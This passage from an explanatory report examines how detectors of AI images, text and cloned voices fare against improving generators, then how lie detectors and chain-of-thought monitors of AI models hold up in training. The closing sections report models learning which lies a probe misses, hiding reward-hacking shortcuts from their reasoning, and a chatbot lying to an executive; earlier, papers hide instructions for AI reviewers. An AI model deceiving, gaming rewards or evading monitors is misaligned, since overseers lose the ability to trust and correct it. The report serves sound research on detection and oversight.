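The detectors' performance fell unevenly. It dipped on a group of generators from late 2021, which included early diffusion models, and dropped sharply on the window that introduced Stable Diffusion. The benchmark can't be used to calculate a monthly rate of decline because its windows contain equal numbers of generators but cover very different lengths of time. One spans two months of 2021, and the last spans more than a year.

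The average loss in the lag model stays the same if recall drops suddenly instead of falling in a straight line. Suppose recall falls by 34.5 points all at once every six months, when a new technique takes over. On the three-month schedule, the operator waits an average of 2.5 months for a release trained on that technique. The average loss is still 34.5 × 2.5/6 = 14.4 points, but the operator would have a detector that works well for three and a half months and then misses more than a third of fakes for two and a half.

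### What to do with old fakes

A developer who retrains has to decide how much old material to include. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* compares several answers on AI-GenBench. These are averages over four networks:

| Training data at each update | AUC on the next window | AUC on known generators | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far, starting from the previous detector | 0.901 | 0.962 | 100% |
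| Everything so far, with the detector's weights reset | 0.867 | 0.933 | 100% |
| Only the newest generators | 0.871 | 0.910 | 23% |
| The newest, plus 20,000 stored images | 0.884 | 0.943 | 36% |
| The newest, plus a shrinking sample of old ones | 0.892 | 0.949 | 43% |

Training only on the newest generators takes little computation, but it makes the detector worse at recognising old ones. Reusing stored images reduces this loss, as an opponent archive does. In the shrinking-sample version, the developer reuses all of a generator's images at the next update, half of them at the one after, then a third, and so on. This takes less than half the computation of full retraining and lowers AUC on the next window by only about 0.01. The saving grows over time because the full collection keeps growing. After 24 windows, or roughly 20 years, an update would take about 12% of the computation of full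 retraining.

Resetting the weights gave poor results here, although Richings and colleagues did better without their old deepfake detector once they had enough new data. The reset detectors may have done worse here because they had less training in total. Detectors made only one pass through the data at each update, and those that kept their weights also kept what they had learned from earlier passes. In a separate experiment, making four passes instead of one raised AUC on the next window by 0.036, about as much as resetting had lowered it.

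Computing time doesn't have to delay a monthly release. The most demanding detector in the original benchmark took 26 hours on one graphics card to complete all nine rounds of training. Fontana and colleagues updated detectors with about 1/155 of the computing needed for full retraining.

### Slowing the decay

Retraining more often helps keep a detector current, but a developer can also try to make each release stay accurate longer. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, tested whether training on images from a wider range of generators would help. They collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Most of these generators were variants of diffusion models that hobbyists and companies had shared on Hugging Face, a site for publishing AI models.

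To separate the effect of generator variety from that of image quantity, they trained each detector on 100,000 images but drew them from as few as 3 generators or as many as 3,333. Detection of images from other generators improved steadily as the number of training generators increased, and began to level off at about 1,000. It improved even for images from GANs, although every training generator was a diffusion model that works on compressed images.

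Differences in generator design matter too. Training on 19 hand-picked generators of several types helped detectors recognise images from commercial models about as well as training on thousands of generators similar to one another, and it took fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked best.

Park and Owens's best detector classified 89.2% of images correctly on a test with 21 unfamiliar generators, but they consider its error rate still too high for many critical uses. The result shows that variety in the training generators helps a detector generalise, but not how many months of decay it prevents, because the unfamiliar generators were not all newer than the ones in training.

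### A market for fakes and detectors

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), Ken Jon Miyachi and Dylan Uys of the company BitMind describe a contest they built that pays people to work on both generating and detecting deepfakes. It runs on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency.

One group of participants runs generators. Others, called validators, send them prompts and check that each image or video matches its prompt and carries a C2PA provenance record. Without these checks, someone could submit genuine photos and collect a reward when detectors failed to flag them. The people who run generators receive ordinary pay and later earn a bonus if their fakes fool many of the current detectors, which gives them a reason to use the newest models and look for settings that detectors handle badly. New material enters the contest about every four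 hours.

A rival group submits detectors. BitMind's software tests them on public collections, on a private set and on fresh fakes from the contest. The score combines M, which measures how well a detector's verdicts match the labels, with B, which measures how accurate its probabilities are. Both run from 0 to 1, and

score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3).

A detector that scores 0.9 for verdicts but 0.5 for probabilities gets 0.63 overall and loses to one that scores 0.8 for each, which gets 0.80. In each round, the whole reward for each category goes to the best detector in it, one for images and one for video.

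BitMind's engineers use a winning design as the basis for their own detector, add to it, train it further and release a dated version to customers. The image detector released on 15 April 2026 averages the results of four networks. Each network alone had an AUC below 0.85 on 2 to 10 of 31 kinds of fake. The combination stayed above 0.85 on all 31, although its overall AUC of 0.934 was only slightly better than the best single network's 0.922.

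This is coevolution in the full sense, since people on each side earn more by responding to the other. The contest is also fairly safe from disengagement because it supplies correctly labelled fakes. Paying only the winner is riskier, because a detector that catches one rare kind of fake but does worse overall earns nothing, and its developer has little reason to keep working on it. The builders mention rewarding several complementary specialists as a possible next step.

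### Does the market keep detectors current?

The builders tested three successive versions of each detector on fixed collections of fakes from recent generators, together with genuine items:

| Image detector | AUC | Video detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 7 November 2025 | 0.864 |
| 11 January 2026 | 0.891 | 29 January 2026 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 15 April 2026 | 0.936 |

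Each update helped, but the test can't show why. Only the November versions were trained without any output from the generators in the test. Later versions had trained on other images or videos from the same generator families, so the gains measure how well the detectors caught up with generators already represented in their training data. The network designs may also have changed. To isolate the value of fresh data, BitMind would have to train the same design with and without the latest few months of material, which it leaves to future work.

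The contest may take in new fakes within hours, but these versions were released two to three months apart. If BitMind released nothing in between, a customer's detector would be more than a month out of date on average, even if each version took no time to prepare.

In a second test, the builders ran the April versions on fakes that participants made more than two months later. The image detector caught 92.3% of 16,068 images, and the video detector caught 80.0% of 17,039 videos. Over three weeks, the share caught fell from 92.9% to 91.7% for images and rose from 78.9% to 81.4% for videos.

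This is better evidence, because none of these items existed when the detectors were trained. But many could still have come from generators whose earlier output was in the training data. Three weeks is also too short to reveal much decay, since at the lag model's rate, recall would fall by less than three points between the first week and the third. The contest contains no genuine media, so the test can't measure false positives, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

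On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of suspicious media from 2024, the April image detector caught 58% of fakes and the video detector only 24%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine items. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 fakes, the image detector would catch 58 fakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine images. The detectors were newer than the fakes, so staleness can't be the main reason for the low recall. Fresh training data evidently doesn't make up for the difficulty of the media people actually submit for checking.

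Some old techniques also remained a problem. On AI-GenBench, the image detector caught only 41% to 53% of fakes from four tools released between 2018 and 2022 and used mostly to replace part of a picture. Its AUC for these tools was at least 0.98, meaning it almost always scored the fakes higher than real images, but its standard threshold was too high to catch many of them. A shop trying to catch this kind of fake, such as a real photo of a vase to which a buyer has added a crack, might catch more by lowering the threshold than by waiting for the next release.

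### Training both sides as one model

BitMind's participants compete, but a single developer could instead train a generator and a detector to help each other. *UniGenDet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with BAGEL, an existing model that can both make images and answer questions about them.

They first trained the model on both tasks together and gave its detector access to the generator's internal encoding of each image. They then froze the detector and trained the generator further. For each real photo, they compared the generator's internal features for a noisy copy with the detector's features for the original, and adjusted the generator to bring the two closer. The generator learned which features of real photos the detector responds to.

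The partnership helped the detector, whose accuracy on one test set fell from 98.0% to 95.0% without access to the generator's encoding. FakeVLM, a separate detector trained on the same collection, reached 98.6% on that set, but the joint model did slightly better on unfamiliar generators (98.1% against 97.1%) and much better on heavily compressed images (91.3% against 80.4%).

The generator's images also became more realistic. Their distance from real images, by a standard measure, fell from 22.9 for BAGEL to 19.4 after the joint training and 17.5 after the second stage.

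Zhang and colleagues call the method co-evolutionary, but the detector stops changing before the generator starts to learn from its features. The main experiments also test the detector on existing image collections, not on images from the improved generator. They show that knowledge useful to one side can help the other, but not which side would lead if the two kept training in turns. A shop that relies on someone else's detector would face more realistic fakes without getting the improved detector.

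### Who supplies the fakes and who pays

A generator's developer is best placed to supply examples, because it can make any number of correctly labelled images before anyone else has access. If it shared them early enough, a detector trained on them could be ready on launch day. Suppose half the decay in the lag model came from generators whose developers did this. On the three-month schedule, the average loss would fall from about 14 points to 7, and average recall would rise from 84% to about 91%. But the developer would bear the cost, while shops, platforms and their users would get most of the benefit. Fraudsters could also switch to generators whose developers shared nothing.

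Academic researchers can fill some of the gap, but they tend to release collections months apart. A contest like BitMind's is faster. Its participants provide the fakes and the computing power, and the network pays them in newly issued currency, so the supply depends partly on what that currency is worth. BitMind has also published 50,399 contest images from 78 participants, and other developers can use them without paying for the contest.

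Retraining also requires recent genuine photos, because new phones and apps process pictures in new ways. Shops and platforms receive such photos every day, but they would need permission to share them and a way to confirm that they are real.

A single shop that rarely receives fakes has little reason to pay for constant retraining, but a detection company can spread the cost over many customers. Those customers then depend on how often the company retrains, which they can check only if it publishes the dates of its training data and releases.

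## Do detectors of AI-written text and cloned voices fare better?

A detector can examine millions of pixel values in a photo but only 100 words in a 100-word product review, and a person might have chosen any of those words. Text detectors were unreliable for years, but the best ones now make very few mistakes on undisguised AI text. They have more trouble with text that someone has altered to evade them, and text is much easier to alter than a photo.

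### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability p to each token, given the tokens before it. The token's surprise is −log p, so likely tokens have low surprise. AI-written text usually has lower average surprise than human text, because language models tend to generate likely words.

The subject of a text affects this average too. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, discuss an AI-written passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The two words rarely appear together, and two detectors failed to recognise the passage as AI-written. A method called Binoculars, from 2024, corrects for the subject by using a second language model:

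score = average surprise of the actual words / average surprise to be expected at those points.

The denominator measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. Suppose an ordinary AI text scores 2.0/2.5 = 0.8, the capybara text 3.2/4.0 = 0.8, and a human text 3.0/2.8 = 1.07. Judged by the numerator alone, the capybara text (3.2) would look more human than the human text (3.0), but the ratio puts both AI texts below the human one.

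A short text gives a poor estimate of average surprise, because a few unusual words can change the average a lot. Suppose surprise averages 3.0 per word in human writing and 2.7 in AI writing, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both, and words vary independently. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that used only this average would catch about 4% of AI texts of 25 words, 13% at 100 words, 53% at 400 and 99% at 1,600. In Thorat and Caines's tests, Binoculars beat the eight other detectors on student essays. On tweets and product reviews, it could not catch half of the AI texts without wrongly flagging more than 5% of the human ones.

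Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Developers typically take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled human and AI examples. The resulting detector can use many features besides predictability, such as frequently used phrases and sentence patterns. Pangram Labs, whose detector did best in several recent tests, looks for texts that its detector misjudges and retrains it on them.

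### From false accusations to low error rates

In January 2023, OpenAI released a text classifier that caught only 26% of AI-written text in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July for low accuracy. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays but very few essays by American eighth-graders. Learners tend to use common words and simple sentences, which makes their writing predictable, and the detectors tended to flag predictable text. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a plagiarism checker to which its staff had submitted more than 75,000 papers in 2022.

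Independent tests since 2025 have found much lower error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews. It also used matching passages from four AI models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, using seven models. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on text from the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

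In each cell below, the first figure is the share of human texts wrongly flagged and the second is the share of undisguised AI texts missed. Ranges cover different kinds of writing and different models.

| Test | Typical length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 80 to 1,000 words | 0–0.8%; 0–2% | 0–2.4%; 0–7% | 0–2.2%; 0–4.5% |
| Saha and colleagues | 350 words | 0%; 1.7% | 1%; 4.2% | Not tested |
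| Epoch AI | 500 words | 0%; 0% | 0%; 1% | 4%; under 1% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it, and Saha and colleagues warn that the companies may have trained their detectors on the old human reviews used in the test. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, that rate would mean 450 false accusations.

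The detectors differ more clearly under a strict limit on false positives. When Jabarian and Imas allowed a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, Pangram missed no more than 0.4% of any model's texts, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed every AI text because it had given about 0.7% of the human passages scores as high as those of AI texts, so the only threshold that met the limit flagged nothing. At a limit of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9%, depending on the model.

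The audit also included an open-source detector trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its AUC on the 2025 models ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the kind of text, so text detectors too get worse over time if nobody updates them.

According to Fortune (2025), heavy users of AI writing tools are good at recognising AI text, and a panel of human judges can beat automated tools in a controlled setting. But few people have this skill, and individual judgments vary.

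### High scores on familiar writing

A detector can get a perfect score and still fail on unfamiliar writing. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which eleven teams tried to separate New York Times articles from versions by six AI models. The best team had an F1 score of 1.0000, and four others scored above 0.99. But the test articles came from the same newspaper and six models as the training articles, all of them from 2024 or earlier. The organisers did not publish false-positive rates.

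Thorat and Caines made a harder collection, DACTYL, by showing eleven AI models examples of human writing to imitate. The average AUC of nine existing detectors ranged from 0.75 to 0.96. Detectors that the researchers trained on the collection scored above 0.99 on its test set. They then tried two of these on student essays from other sources, including essays by South Korean university students writing in English:

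| Detector and threshold | Familiar essays: human flagged | Familiar essays: AI caught | New essays: human flagged | New essays: AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, 50 out of 100 | 0.09% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Second detector, 50 out of 100 | 1.8% | 97% | 5.9% | 91% |
| Second detector, 95 out of 100 | 0.35% | 95% | 0.66% | 84% |

The first detector looked safer in its developers' test but flagged nine in ten human essays from outside that test as AI-written. A school that relied on the developers' test could have repeated the false accusations of 2023.

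The researchers trained the second detector specifically to rank AI texts above human ones at low false-positive rates. It was also a larger network, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. When they tried both methods on each of five networks, the new one gave better results on these essays for four of them.

### When someone alters the text

Companies sell tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, so deliberate evasion is much easier to document for text than for images. For images, most of the measured decline in detector performance came from generators that weren't designed to evade detection.

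Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one such tool. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of any group of passages before the rewriting, but missed between 26% and 77% afterward. Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the rewritten passages and Pangram up to 5%. It is unclear from the audit whether the tool's makers had tuned it against particular detectors. Rewriting can also damage a text. In one of the published examples, the tool added a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that the original did not mention.

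A generator can also evade detection without a separate tool. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, compared with 1% or less of the text from plain prompts. They missed about a quarter of the scientific passages but at most 5% of the fiction.

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) tested how a detector fares when the generator has access to its scores. The researchers trained a simple detector of writing style and chose five texts by Claude Opus 4.7, each 100 to 200 words long, that it confidently classed as AI-written. An AI agent then revised each text twenty times, receiving the detector's score after every attempt. By the end, two of the five were classed as human and a third came very close. All five scores were still moving towards "human" when the experiment stopped.

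Five texts are a small sample, and the detector was a research model that was not updated during the test. A company could retrain its detector or limit how often a customer can check similar drafts. Still, the result shows that seeing a detector's scores can help even an evader who starts far behind.

The same study found that AI models share some habits of style. A detector trained only on Claude's texts had an AUC of 0.913 on GPT-5.5's texts, and one trained on GPT-5.5's had an AUC of 0.888 on Claude's. But length alone separated GPT-5.5's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.880, so the apparent detection of style was partly detection of length.

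Altered text often remains detectable. Saha and colleagues rewrote fully AI-generated peer reviews to evade detection, but Pangram still classed 92.8% of them as at least partly AI-written, and GPTZero classed 86.7% that way. When an AI model had only polished a human review, the extra rewriting made the review more likely to be flagged as fully AI-written.

Differences too small to judge a single text can still be measured across many texts. Saha and colleagues scored each review by how closely it resembled AI-written reviews of the same paper. The distribution of scores varied with the amount of AI help, but the distributions overlapped so much that many polished human reviews scored the same as fully AI-written ones. A conference could use such scores to study its reviews as a group, but not to accuse an individual reviewer.

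Retraining a generator can also make its text harder to detect. Thorat and Caines retrained small models to specialise in one kind of writing. All nine existing detectors were worse at recognising tweets, reviews and abstracts from the specialised models than from the ordinary versions. Detectors trained on output from similar models did much better, and one was almost perfect on news, but even the best did worse overall on the specialised models' text than on ordinary AI text.

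### Rules and evasion in peer review

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Both authors and reviewers now use AI. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and reviewers with more papers to judge have more reason to use AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four conferences after ChatGPT's release.

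In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using AI language models, but some authors evidently expected reviewers to use them anyway. An audit that July found 18 papers online with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, many asking for a favourable review.

In 2026, ICML's organisers themselves hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make an AI model leave a secret mark in its review. Because the organisers chose the mark at random, they could calculate how often it would appear by chance, as with a watermark. In tests of this approach, the marks appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. ICML identified several hundred reviews that broke its rules and rejected papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

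That year, ICML also replaced its general ban with two policies. One prohibited all use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied the results with a randomised experiment and an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the looser policy. But 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one use that it prohibited.

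The ban therefore reduced AI use without ending it. Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser policy, which also suggests that the ban reduced AI use. But its results suggest more AI use under the ban than reviewers admitted. Some reviewers may not have disclosed their AI use even in an anonymous survey, heavy users may have been less likely to answer it, and the detector may have made mistakes. Assignment to a policy had almost no effect on which papers ICML accepted.

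The looser policy is harder to enforce with a text detector, because it depends on what a reviewer used AI to do, not only on whether they used it. In Saha and colleagues' tests, an AI model polished human-written reviews, and Pangram and GPTZero then classed about 3% of them as fully AI-written. If all 75,000 reviews at a conference were honest but polished, that rate would lead to about 2,250 false accusations.

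Detectors also affect authors. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, rejected 178 of 969 position papers in 2026 for substantial AI use. The results of its audit depended heavily on the detector's settings. Pangram gave 28.2% of the papers its highest AI score when it examined them whole, but an analysis in 100-word windows put only 12.7% in the high-confidence group. The organisers also considered authors' own statements about their AI use.

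Each side has clearly responded to the other in these cases, but the evidence for a continuing race is incomplete. Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 sources and found that studies rarely track a rule, the evasion it causes and the next rule in the same place. They also cite research showing that detected AI writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies, so some rules may have little effect.

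### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. American regulators proposed a $6 million fine for the political consultant responsible.

The longest public record of voice detection comes from ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015. Organisers supply genuine and fake recordings for training and test detectors on other recordings, including fakes made by methods not used in the training set. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags.

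| Year | Test recordings | Winner's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Fakes made by five familiar methods | 0.4% |
| 2015 | Fakes made by five new methods | 2.0% |
| 2019 | Fakes made by 13 methods, 11 of them new | 0.2% |
| 2021 | Speech sent over telephone and internet lines | 1.3% |
| 2021 | Compressed audio, including fakes from other collections | 15.6% |
| 2024 | New methods only; teams used only the supplied training data | 8.6% |
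| 2024 | New methods only; teams could use models trained on other speech | 2.6% |

The rates do not form a trend, because the organisers made the task harder in different ways. New methods of faking caused few problems in 2019, when the recordings were clean and came from the same source as the training data. Compression and unfamiliar recordings caused far more trouble in 2021. The 2024 edition used speech that about 2,000 people recorded on their own equipment, and it included attacks designed to fool detectors. Access to models trained on other speech cut the winning error rate by more than two thirds, much as varied training helps image detectors.

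Detectors have done even worse on recordings from the internet. In 2022, Nicolas Müller and colleagues collected 37.9 hours of audio of politicians and celebrities, 17.2 hours of it fake. They trained a dozen detector designs on the 2019 contest data, and the best had an equal error rate of about 34% on the new collection. Published audio detectors also did about as badly as video and image detectors on the suspicious media from 2024 that Chandra and colleagues gathered.

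Because so few callers to a typical call centre use cloned voices, even an error rate of 2.6% would make most flags there wrong.

### Text, voices and images compared

| | Text | Voices | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in one item | Little in a short message, much more in a long essay | Thousands of measurements per second, but phone lines remove some | Millions of pixel values, but compression removes fine traces |
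| Cost of adapting | Low: rewriting tools are quick and cheap | Higher: the result must still sound like a particular person | Varies: switching generators is easy, but the picture must still show what it claims to |
| Access to the detector | Often public, with scores | Often hidden behind a phone system | Public tools exist, but a platform can keep its own private |

Text reaches the detector exactly as the writer sent it, whereas a platform may compress a photo and a phone line removes part of a voice. A text detector therefore has to handle fewer changes unrelated to AI, which may help explain the low error rates in recent tests.

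A person can reword a paragraph and check at a glance that it still makes sense, and detector companies will score the new version for anyone who pays. In the Chicago audit, Pangram charged about 2.3 cents per passage on average. At that price, scoring twenty drafts would cost less than 50 cents. A company that sells text detection to teachers and publishers can limit repeated checks, but it can't easily keep evaders from becoming customers. A bank, by contrast, can keep its voice detector private and tell a rejected caller nothing about the score.

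## Do monitors of deceptive AI systems face the same race?

A fraudster who wants to get past a bank's voice detector has to find out how it works. An AI system that deceives its developer is in a different position, because the developer trains both the system and its monitor. The system can adapt to the monitor only if the developer lets the monitor's outputs influence the system's training, on purpose or by accident.

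### What monitors read and what they look for

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that works for an entertainment app. Its instructions include a log entry stating that on 1 September a faulty filter recommended age-inappropriate content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, the chatbot replies that everything has been normal.

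A monitor that reads only the chatbot's answers has to compare them with the log. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning may find a plan to keep the incident quiet. A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The simplest monitor of this kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

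Written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can be especially useful to monitors. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested monitors on programming tasks in which the model o3-mini sometimes cheated. Reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. But this works only if the model writes down what it is planning. Monitoring a model's activations doesn't require written plans, but only someone who can run the model's network can do it.

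Researchers also define deception in different ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This excludes honest mistakes and invented facts. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not consider intention and counts an output as deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the system's own and acting reasonably on that belief would benefit the system.

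Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts information earlier in the conversation, a narrower rule that is easier to check. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) also count a system as deceptive if it stays silent about something others need to know. If the chatbot had changed the subject instead of denying the incident, it would have been deceptive by their definition but not by Cundy and Gleave's. Rates of deception from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

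### How verdicts reach the model

Monitoring alone does not teach a model to evade the monitor, because the model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. If the monitor's outputs play no part in that training, new versions may still become easier or harder to monitor, but only as a side effect of other changes. Most image generators have likewise changed without anyone trying to evade detectors.

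The model starts to adapt when the developer rewards answers that pass the monitor or penalises those that don't. Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, 20 of them deceptive, and discards every version the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90% of the deceptive versions and none of the honest ones, 82 versions remain and 2 of them are deceptive. The share of deceptive versions has fallen from 20% to about 2%, but the monitor has already passed the remaining two, so running it again will not find them.

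### Training a model with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave measured the effect of using a detector's verdicts in training. They used AI models to generate roughly 65,000 examples like the one about the app, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Using the correct labels for 5% of these, they trained a linear probe to recognise deceptive answers from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

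They then simulated people who label the remaining examples by choosing the better answer in each pair. Cheap labellers prefer a lie unless the detector flags it, in which case an expert checks the answer and marks it down. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labeller prefers the lie is

e^(points for the lie) / (e^(points for the lie) + e^(points for the truth)),

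which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but that does not follow from its formula.)

If a model can't predict which lies the detector will catch, a lie earns on average

2 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 2 − 3r

points, where r is the detector's recall. The truth always earns 1 point, so honesty pays whenever recall is above one third. But a model that learns which lies get through can earn 2 points every time, however good the detector is.

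Whether the models learned this depended partly on the training method. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question. A second network, trained on the labels, scores them, and the model shifts towards the answers that score best. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns only from the existing pairs of answers and never tries out its own. These are results for individual models, the trained ones measured on 100 questions each:

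| Training | Detector's recall | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a detector of 57% recall, a lie chosen at random would score only 0.29 points on average. The model still lied almost all the time, so it must have learned which lies the detector would miss. Training with a detector of 95% recall produced a model that lied much less than the original.

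Between these two cases, GRPO models switched abruptly from lying to honesty at a recall of roughly 60% to 75%, depending on how the second network was trained. Above 90% recall, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights were all reliably honest. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, and their rate of lying changed gradually.

A detector with high recall leaves few successful lies to learn from. Of the roughly 62,000 lies in the training pairs, a detector with 57% recall would miss about 27,000, while one with 95% recall would miss about 3,000. This resembles disengagement, in which a side that loses nearly every contest learns little, but here the stall favours the developer. The protection may weaken as models become able to learn from fewer examples. When Cundy and Gleave gave the second network more precise information about which lies had got past the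 detector, training needed a recall of about 75% to produce honest models, up from about 60%.

A limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point also mattered. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the model maximises

reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed and β sets the strength of the penalty. At a recall of about 68%, models with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, while a strong enough penalty brought the rate close to zero. At a recall of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. With β at 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The penalty protects honesty only if the starting model is fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong one is practical for the largest models, whose developers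 use ever weaker limits.

Many of the lies that passed scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The detector used the original model's activations as that model processed the new model's answers. The new model could therefore evade it only through the wording of its answers, so the experiment does not show that models learn to hide deception in their own activations.

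### What good recall costs

The detector caught 91% of lies while wrongly flagging about 1% of honest answers. When it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest answers, it caught about 68% of lies. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to wrongly flag more than 10% of honest answers.

A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for labelling. Suppose a developer has 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. The detector would send 91 lies and 999 honest answers to the experts. To catch as many lies with random checks, the experts would have to read about 91,000 answers. Random checks do have the advantage that an answer's wording cannot affect whether it is selected.

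A developer could save money on experts by accepting the detector's verdict without review. In early tests, models became mostly honest when the detector's recall was 80% to 90%, but lying increased again at higher recall. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the models learned what the detector responds to from honest answers it had wrongly flagged.

Media detectors tend to lose accuracy as generators improve, but this lie detector worked better on larger models:

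| Model size, in billions of weights | AUC | Estimated recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.981 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.989 | 82% |
| 8 | 0.993 | 87% |
| 70 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column assumes that scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. Its figure for the 8-billion-parameter model is slightly too low; the actual figure was about 91%. Larger models may represent the difference between true and false answers more clearly, which would help a probe. But Cundy and Gleave did not run the full training on the largest model, so they could not test whether that model would also be quicker to find lies that the probe misses.

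### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that such pressure reached a model's written reasoning by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the reasoning too during a training run. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem.

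Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. The recall of a monitor that recognised every mentioned shortcut would have fallen from 89% to 64%. Because the model mentioned fewer shortcuts, anyone who judged the training only by the reasoning would have concluded that it was working.

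In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward system, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Still, this was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to the 2026 essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. The essay suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of finding no faulty episodes in 100 samples would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Such a check would miss an error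 in 0.01% of episodes, like one that affected an earlier model, 99% of the time.

Exposure alone does not show that the model learned to hide anything. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the affected tasks, which included office work and using a computer, probably rewarded only the result. Another replied that a model acting as judge could easily have marked down a stated plan to cheat. The essay suggests a different possible cause of less open reasoning in Anthropic's models. They do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training on the answers may also change the reasoning. If so, hiding the reasoning from the reward does not fully protect it.

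### Should monitors stay out of training?

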